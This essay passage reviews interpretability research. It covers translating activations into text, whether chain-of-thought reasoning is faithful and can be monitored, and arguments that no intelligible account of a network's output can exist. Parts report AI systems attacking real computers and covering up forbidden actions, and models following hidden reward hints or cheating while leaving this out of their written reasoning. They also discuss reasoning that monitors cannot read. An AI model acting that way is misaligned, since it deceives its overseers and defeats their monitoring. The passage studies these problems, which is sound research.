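A good score doesn't prove that a description is true. The two copies could develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

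The bigger problem is that the descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

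These checks compare a description with the text the model was reading. No such text exists for the model's reasoning, so researchers can only assume that claims about reasoning are reliable in the same circumstances. Interventions provide some independent evidence. In the carrot poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. At a suitable strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

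In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common. Because the edit didn't specify an answer, its effect is better evidence that the descriptions had captured a reason for the model's choice.

The method also led researchers to a verifiable reason why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly identified the user's first language as Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

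A description of this kind is easy to understand, but it covers the contents of one internal state and doesn't explain how that state leads to the next. It therefore works best as a source of hypotheses. In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions first suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the researchers then made the attribution graph to check this.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

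On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Dallas study, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old aim as fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

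One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These changes suggest that two of the best-equipped groups no longer expect a complete account soon enough to make it their priority. They don't show that a complete account is impossible, and only two months before Lindsey's announcement, Cammarata had argued that the outlook was far better than he had feared.

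Lindsey's other reasons concern what people now need to know. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to find out what led to a particular action, and a few well-tested causes may be enough to explain it.

Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write, because more of their reasoning may not appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

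## Whether a model's written reasoning is the logic of its answer

Current language models usually write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. The steps are in order and in ordinary language, and a reader can often check that each one follows from the last. A chain of thought therefore seems to meet three of the four conditions for a sequential logic, without the work of building an attribution graph. The remaining condition, faithfulness, is in doubt. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already given its answer to 36 + 59 when it explained the sum by carrying the 1, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and so could at least help to produce it.

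### How writing adds depth

A language model's own tokens become part of its next input, a loop that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe with a rule that comes to

$$x_{k+1}=x_k\cdot f(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the text after k written tokens, f is one run of the network, and the dot means "followed by".

Feeding each written token back into the model matters because each run has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but that information also moves only upwards. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token. In one run, a model with 60 layers can do a calculation of at most 60 layers in which each step depends on the last. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the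 limit rises to about 60,000.

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. "Move the third cup to the front" gives CABDE. "Move the last cup to third place" then gives CAEBD. Anyone who writes down the order after each instruction can follow a list of any length. A network's layers could instead combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes three rounds for 8 instructions and ten for 1,024, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide. According to earlier results that Merrill and Sabharwal build on, no shortcut avoids this unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

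Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit of writing depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input's length, n. If it grows only as the logarithm of n (about ten tokens for 1,024 instructions), the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can track the cups, or any other process that moves between a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a power of n, such as finding whether a route connects two places in a city of one-way streets.

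These proofs concern idealised versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They show that suitable weights exist but do not show that training will find them. They also do not establish which problems a particular model can solve without writing. A model with dozens of layers might in principle handle hundreds of cup instructions in one run.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible orders. Models that wrote down the current order as they went solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased that text before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models trained to answer without writing solved short lists but failed on longer ones, though models with more layers could solve longer lists than those with fewer.

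### Three roles for the same text

Suppose a model writes a correct list of cup orders and then gives the final order. The list could have played any of three roles:

- The text carries the computation. The model works out each order from the one it has just written, and would lose track without it.
- The text accompanies a computation done elsewhere. The list of instructions is short enough for the layers to find the final order in one run, and the written orders are correct but unnecessary.
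- The text is a story told afterwards. The prompt happened to contain the final order, the model copied it, and the written orders only make the answer look like the result of working.

The words could be identical in all three cases, so reading them more closely won't show which case applies. The roles can also mix. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2024 study in which models solved problems through a shortcut and through the written steps at the same time, much as two routes led from Dallas to Austin. A role can also change partway through. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

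### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning was made up after the answer by giving the model a known reason for an answer and checking whether that reason appears in the text. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

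Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. It used multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another appeared to be leaked code for marking the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

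Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that presented an option as their own earlier answer, doing so only 35.5% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who skipped the reasoning would usually have missed them.

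The newest measurements come from *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its newer models rarely followed hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood found that newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. Perhaps a right answer is easier to justify without mentioning the hint.

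These percentages depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. In one of Redwood's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether a court would admit evidence of an oral agreement about a price. A tag in the prompt gave the answer as B. R1 wrote that it "should align with that" and gave a legal argument for B. An older Claude model rated this faithful. A newer one rated it unfaithful, on the grounds that the argument would have led to B anyway. But the test counts only questions that the model answered differently without the hint, which suggests that the argument alone was not enough. Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1 and suspects that the choice of judge is part of the reason.

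Many of the newest commercial models also show users only a summary of their reasoning. Disclosure rates for these models are therefore measured on the summary, which could leave out a hint that appeared in the full text.

When a model's written reasoning rarely mentions the planted influences that changed its answers, that is good evidence that the reasoning can leave out a real cause. Frequent mentions are weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because the test covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

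### Altering or erasing the text

Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer by changing the text. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a sentence declaring that a wrong option was clearly right.

For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning changes from decorative to "load-bearing" as tasks get harder for the model.

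However, a task can be hard without needing many steps. Among the exam subjects, one of the highest rates, 53.7%, was for "global facts", where most questions test what the model knows. A model that is unsure of a fact may go along with a confident falsehood. The evidence from arithmetic is less ambiguous. On three computational tasks, including multistep arithmetic, misleading sentences caused wrong answers in 18.6% to 24.2% of cases. Changing a number in multistep arithmetic caused wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, as one would expect if later steps take their numbers from the text.

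A low rate of inserted errors reaching the answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the written reasoning. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has used the altered text and corrected it. Jia and Mu found that fewer errors reached the answer in a model with extra training in reasoning.

When He and colleagues erased the text altogether, the accuracy of open reasoning models on competition maths fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Putting the sentences in random order did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing them. The model had already finished writing before the sentences were shuffled, and one of them often stated the answer, so the answer was often still in the text. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the text, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. On real maths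 problems, then, the erasure test shows that models take their answers from the text, but it is weaker evidence that they needed each step to reach those answers.

Another kind of test leaves the written reasoning unchanged and removes the knowledge behind one of its steps from the model's weights. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on that knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that faithfulness measured this way is related, but asymmetrically, to faithfulness measured by editing the text. A model can therefore look faithful on one test and not on the other.

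### When the model cannot do without it

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) partly defend written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that on long serial problems a transformer has to use the text as working memory, so its reasoning must pass through words that people can read. This helps to explain the hint results, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything, so the hint need not appear in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. The cup experiments and the altered arithmetic also suggest this.

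But a model can depend on its text even when people can't read it. He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or legible. A model could number the 60 orders of the cups and write "41, 7, 22". The computation would pass through the text, but nobody without the key could follow it. Training can also lead a model to disclose less in its text. In a small experiment, training on the written thoughts raised the share of cheating left out of them from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

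Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) proposed measuring the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this measure to models with public weights and found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. But the measure gives only an upper limit, and models can learn to get closer to it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes to their design have the same effect. The researchers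 expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide to what more intelligent models are doing.

One such change caused a public argument in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The reported technique, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Running 60 layers three times gives a depth of 180, which raises the limit but does not remove it. But a model that could repeat its layers for as long as a problem required would no longer need the text for extra depth, so Korbak and colleagues' argument would not apply to it.

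OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether the technique explains Astra's shorter reasoning. According to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation with an introduction, Raschka thinks it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its working. If so, the shorter text would be harmless in itself, but people would still have fewer steps to read.

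### What happens between two written steps

Even when a model does its computation in the text, an opaque network produces every word. In the cup example, this only limits how detailed the account can be. Nobody may know which neurons turned CABDE into CAEBD, but a researcher can replace the first order with BACDE and check whether the model now writes BAECD. If the model keeps writing the correct order after such changes, the researcher has good evidence that each line depends on the one before it in the way the instruction requires. Similarly, a doctor using MYCIN didn't need to know how the computer's circuits applied a rule. If a model wrote down the order only after every hundredth instruction, its account would be less detailed and harder to check, but it could still be faithful.

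Judgements are more difficult. Suppose a bank's language model writes that an applicant's income is 0.9 and their debt is 0.6, that this debt is too heavy for the income, and that the bank should refuse the loan. The figures are copied from the application and the refusal follows from the word "heavy", so the only step in dispute is the model's choice of that word. A single run of the network could have weighed the applicant's postcode as well as the income and debt, and the text need not mention it. Every sentence might be true and the decisive reason still be missing, as it was with the hints. Asking the model to explain "heavy" would produce more text that could omit the same reason.

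Investigators can still use the written steps to choose what to test. The bank could change only the postcode, run the model again several times, and check whether the output still tends to describe the debt as heavy. Researchers with access to the weights could also make an attribution graph for the word "heavy". That would take far less work than graphing every token of a long reply, though the result might be unclear.

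## Arguments that no intelligible logic can exist in general

None of the methods so far gives a short, complete and faithful account of a large network's output. Better tools might, but some critics argue that no tool ever will. They argue variously that short explanations take too long to compute, that none exist, that each network has too many, or that people could not follow them.

### The cost of finding a reason

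*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) ranks types of model by how much computing it takes to answer questions about their decisions. In one example, a journal's program rejects a paper. The paper's author might ask for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the shortest list of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else it contains. The answer could be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.

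For a linear model, this is easy. A program ranks the facts by how strongly each one pushes the score towards the actual decision, then takes facts from the top until the decision would survive the worst possible values of all the others. In a deep network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so ranking fails. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by building logic out of ReLU neurons. If every input is 0 or 1, the neurons

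$$\max(0,\;1-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

compute "not x" and "x₁ and x₂". Anyone can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network. A fast method of explaining every network would also solve puzzles for which most theorists think no fast method exists.

Their results cover four questions. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A decision diagram, such as a decision tree, is a flow chart of questions.

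| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Do any k facts guarantee it? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many of the inputs with these facts get a "yes"? | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |

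For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. The third question is harder for deep networks because even checking a proposed solution is hard, as the second row shows. For example, if a bank told an applicant that two facts guaranteed a refusal, the applicant might have no quick way to check this, even with full access to the network.

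Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about the inside of a network, such as whether a small set of neurons would give the same output with all the others switched off. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 100. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for a single input and harder for all inputs at once. It remains hard even when the network is shallow or when the set only has to be close to the smallest possible.

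These results suggest the following argument:

1. A short logic for an output has to identify a small set of facts or neurons that accounts for it.
2. For networks in general, no fast method can find the smallest such set, unless most theorists are wrong about what computers can do.
3. Therefore no practical method can supply a short logic for every network's outputs.

The usual reply is that "networks in general" includes networks built to encode the hardest possible puzzles, and that trained networks may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Programs for NP-complete logic problems often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it because the circuits researchers find are often unfaithful or larger than necessary.

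A second reply is that people rarely need the smallest reason. Finding it is hard even for a decision tree, which most people would call readable, because 20 facts can form about a million possible sets. A program could instead drop the facts one at a time, restoring any fact without which the rest no longer guarantee the output. This takes 20 checks and leaves a reason with no unnecessary facts, though perhaps not the shortest one. Each check is fast for a tree but is itself a hard problem for a deep network, so the shortcut helps less with networks.

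Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker target that is also feasible for networks, a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. A program can switch off neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, and then restore the last one. By repeatedly halving the list instead, it could find such a point, where the output changes, among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may still include thousands of useless neurons, so it is far from a readable explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for automatic methods with provable guarantees.

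The hardness results also concern how hard explanations are to find, not whether they exist. Every output has a smallest sufficient reason, even if no computer could find it in time to be useful.

### Computations that just happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram argues that there is often no short explanation to find. His central idea is computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its result than to carry out all its steps.

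Most of Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid in which one of two simple rules sets each cell's colour from the row above. The aim is to arrange the rules so that a pattern starting from one black cell survives for exactly 50 rows. A program changes the rule at one random position, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats. It succeeds easily, but different runs give very different solutions, most with no visible plan. A person could solve the problem by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but the program usually misses that solution.

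Wolfram's reasoning comes to this:

1. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it.
2. Most of the computations that work, and that training can find, are irreducible.
3. Therefore a trained network typically has no general explanation of how it works, only a trace.

Wolfram compares the result to a wall that someone builds from stones found lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones happened to be there.

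The second premise is the weak point. Surviving for exactly 50 rows is an arbitrary task with little structure for a solution to exploit. Naming state capitals is different, because a network can use one representation of Texas to answer many questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features did affect its answer in the expected way. Simple networks have also learned mathematical algorithms for addition on a clock face. Still, nobody knows how much of a large model resembles the Texas case rather than the grid.

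Wolfram also leaves what he calls a loophole, which is that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility". These are regularities that people can describe briefly, such as the laws that govern a gas made of countless colliding molecules. It isn't known whether a network's regularities concern anything people want to know, but modest ones may be enough to explain a single output. Similarly, nobody can explain the pattern of the whole wall, but it's easy to see that one stone stays up because it rests on two others.

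### Fitting a large model into a short explanation

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced AI. The first is that some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible:

1. A large network's decision depends on billions of factors.
2. An explanation that includes them all is too long to understand.
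3. An explanation that leaves some out is not completely accurate.
4. Therefore no explanation of such a decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

Yampolskiy imagines a mortgage program that considers 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

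The third premise is wrong because an incomplete statement can still be true. Suppose two facts add 5 and 4 to an applicant's score, the other 98 can each move it up or down by at most 0.05, and any score above 0 means approval. Together the 98 can subtract at most 4.9, so the score is at least 4.1. "These two facts guaranteed the approval" is then completely accurate and easy to understand, although the other facts also affected the score. But if all 100 facts matter about equally, a short sufficient reason may not exist.

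Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are $2^N$ strings of N binary digits but only $2^N-1$ shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some strings therefore can't be compressed, but this doesn't show that a trained network's decisions are among them. An explanation also doesn't have to preserve enough information to rebuild the network.

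The second claim is that people would not understand some accurate explanations. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by proving that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies at each turn, the proof would have to cover $3^{11}$, or 177,147, lines of play. A strong player might understand that the sacrifice draws the king into the open, but this would not prove that the checkmate was unavoidable. Yampolskiy's argument is good against people who insist on complete explanations, but much weaker against those who want the main reason.

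*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, makes a similar argument against research on neurons and circuits. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can keep in mind takes about a kilobyte, or a billionth as much. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if so little text could capture what the model does, something far simpler might be able to replace the model.

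That is a reasonable argument about explaining a whole model, but the comparison is misleading for a single output. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" takes less than 100 bytes and describes part of what the model did, though it couldn't replace the model. Much of a model's size comes from facts and skills that a given answer doesn't use.

Their broader case rests on an analogy:

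1. Large models are complex systems, with countless weak connections between their parts.
2. Scientists usually study complex systems through large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule of air.
3. Therefore researchers should study large-scale patterns in AI models, and should not expect to spell out a model's reasoning step by step from its smallest parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with past results in the field. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying one ability of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found neurons that seemed to be involved, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that short explanations tend to leave out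 unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The comparison helps show that experiments are possible, because researchers can rerun a network and change any part of it. But people built the training process without choosing what the weights would represent. Gao and Ganguli still felt that they didn't understand their networks, even though they knew every connection in them.

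Potts concedes that interpretability has done little for safety so far. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice about where to put resources, but it doesn't show that step-by-step explanations are impossible. They themselves favour representation engineering, a way of finding meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. It might reveal that a model treats a request as dangerous, which would be one intelligible step.

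### Several explanations for one network

A different worry is that a network can have several explanations that all pass the tests. Four hidden neurons are enough to create the problem. Suppose a network has to switch on when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. It computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-1),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,a-b),\quad h_4=\max(0,\,b-a)$$

and switches on if $h_1-2h_2+h_3+h_4$ is above 0.5. One researcher switches off the last two neurons and finds that the first two give the right answer for all four possible inputs. The explanation is "at least one input is on, and not both". Another researcher switches off the first two and finds that the last two also give the right answers. Now the explanation is "a is on without b, or b is on without a". Neither circuit contains a superfluous neuron.

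Researchers have found this kind of ambiguity in small trained networks. More than one algorithm could pass a demanding test in which they swapped internal values between runs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Even a single algorithm could fit several different parts of the same network equally well. The resulting argument has three steps:

1. If an explanation is the logic of an output, it must be the only one that fits.
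2. The available tests let several incompatible explanations through.
3. Therefore passing these tests does not establish that an explanation is the logic of the output.

In the four-neuron example, more tests on the whole network show that each researcher had found part of the logic and mistaken it for the whole. When a is on and b is off, the total is 2. Switching off $h_1$ alone lowers the total to 1, so the output stays on, although the first explanation predicts that it will go off. Switching off $h_3$ alone also leaves the output on, contrary to the second explanation. Only an account that includes both routes predicts all the results.

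Sometimes no test can distinguish two accounts, because they predict the same result for everything anyone can do to the network. People who want to predict or control the network can then use either. Someone who wants to know what the network was really doing has a harder choice, and may have to require an explanation to meet several standards at once. But the first premise is too strong, because a loan refusal can have two sufficient reasons that are both true.

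### Rules of thumb in place of an algorithm

Perhaps a model can have understandable parts that never form a sequence. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one part at a time with those from a different arithmetic prompt, to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. They measured this by holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation, so that only the circuit could respond to the particular numbers. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and later layers.

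Each important neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Such rules could produce an answer in combination. In a hypothetical example, one rule adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points, while 168 and 178 get two.

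Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums usually fell less. No single rule was essential, because several others supported the same answer. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memory. An opponent of step-by-step explanation can argue as follows:

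1. A sequential logic for a sum has to describe a procedure that leads to the answer.
2. The model has no such procedure, only many rules that act independently.
3. Therefore it has no sequential logic to find.

The second premise can be challenged. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models add with an algorithm called the Clock. The models represent a number partly as positions on circles of different sizes, like the hands of a clock, and add two numbers by adding their angles. For example, to add 36 and 59 on a circle with ten marks, spaced 36 degrees apart, the 6 in 36 becomes 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 becomes 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of 95.

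The two findings may be more similar than they seem, because a neuron that reads part of this circle could easily appear to follow a rule for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as part of a more complicated mechanism that also covers subtraction, multiplication and division. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

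Even if the bag of rules is the full explanation, it gives people reasons they can understand. "The answer is between 150 and 180, and it ends in 8" means the same thing with its two parts in either order. The explanation also needs to include how strongly each rule acted. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more rules, on average, than sums it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A list of the rules without their strengths would have made the wrong answers look better supported.

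### Explanations that nobody can follow

Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who uses AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science". The argument behind this fear is that people can follow a step only if they have the concepts in it. A network may solve a problem with concepts that no person has, and then nobody could understand even a faithful explanation of the solution.

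But people can learn new concepts. Been Kim of Google DeepMind and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They looked for concepts in its internal activations and kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. Their performance improved even though they received no explanation in words, and Newsroom America notes that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves.

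This is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. It is also unclear how fully the players understood the ideas. A grandmaster might learn to find AlphaZero's move without being able to say why it works, and that new skill would not help explain the move. Scientists need to justify their methods to one another, and science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.

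Krenn is also hopeful that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break difficult solutions into manageable pieces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to early research in which interpretability helped people understand patterns that AI had found in biological data. These examples show that the limits of human understanding can move, but not that people can come to understand every concept in a network.

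### Whether striking behaviour always has a reason

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the *AlgZoo* networks, expects the opposite. It conjectures that when a computation does something that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random computation, there is always a reason that a computer can check quickly.

A precise version concerns reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple operations that turn each string of 3n binary digits into a different one. (These are circuits in the computing sense, not parts of a neural network.) Take n = 10. There are about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

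$$e^{-1024}\approx 10^{-445}$$

If a circuit nevertheless has this property, luck is not a believable explanation. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a written reason that a single fast program could check, with a length that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The program must reject every supposed reason for at least 99% of random circuits. It may make mistakes about the remaining 1%, so a reason can fall short of a full proof. This allowance matters because short proofs probably don't exist for every case, as with checking sufficient reasons.

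If the conjecture is true, and something similar holds for trained networks, it counts against the idea that impressive abilities just happen to work. Wolfram's grids don't refute it, because a program that tries thousands of changes can be expected to find a few lucky ones, so surviving for exactly 50 rows may not be a coincidence that needs a deeper reason. The conjecture is a much weaker answer to the other arguments. It implies that there is a fast way to check the reason, but not that there is a fast way to find it or that people could read it. An explanation with a trillion lines could still qualify for a circuit with a million parts.

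A related project turns explanations into proofs about how well a network performs. Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The most direct way to prove its accuracy is to run all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. If researchers understand that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, they could instead check how much more attention it gives the larger number in each of 4,096 pairs, and how well it copies each of the 64 numbers. These 4,160 checks could be enough to guarantee a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs.

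Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. This offers a way to compare rival explanations without relying on which one sounds better. The main difficulty was noise in the weights. Each irregularity had little effect alone, but a proof had to allow for the possibility that their effects all added up to a larger error, which weakened the guarantee.

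The *AlgZoo* networks show how far researchers are from explaining even simple systems this thoroughly. At four bytes per parameter, the largest network fills less than six kilobytes, so the difficulty of reducing terabytes to a paragraph can't account for the failure to explain it. These failures don't prove that no explanations exist, and very small networks may be unusually hard to explain because each weight has to serve several purposes. The team also wants to account for a network's performance across all its inputs, which is much harder than explaining one output. But the networks seriously challenge the expectation that an intelligible logic will appear as soon as a system is small enough to inspect.

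## Whether the demand is reasonable

Critics of deep networks conclude that people should not rely on a system for serious decisions unless somebody understands why it produces its outputs. Someone could accept everything the critics say about opacity and still reject this conclusion. People already rely on doctors and judges whose thinking nobody can trace, and they took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

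### What people know about their own reasons

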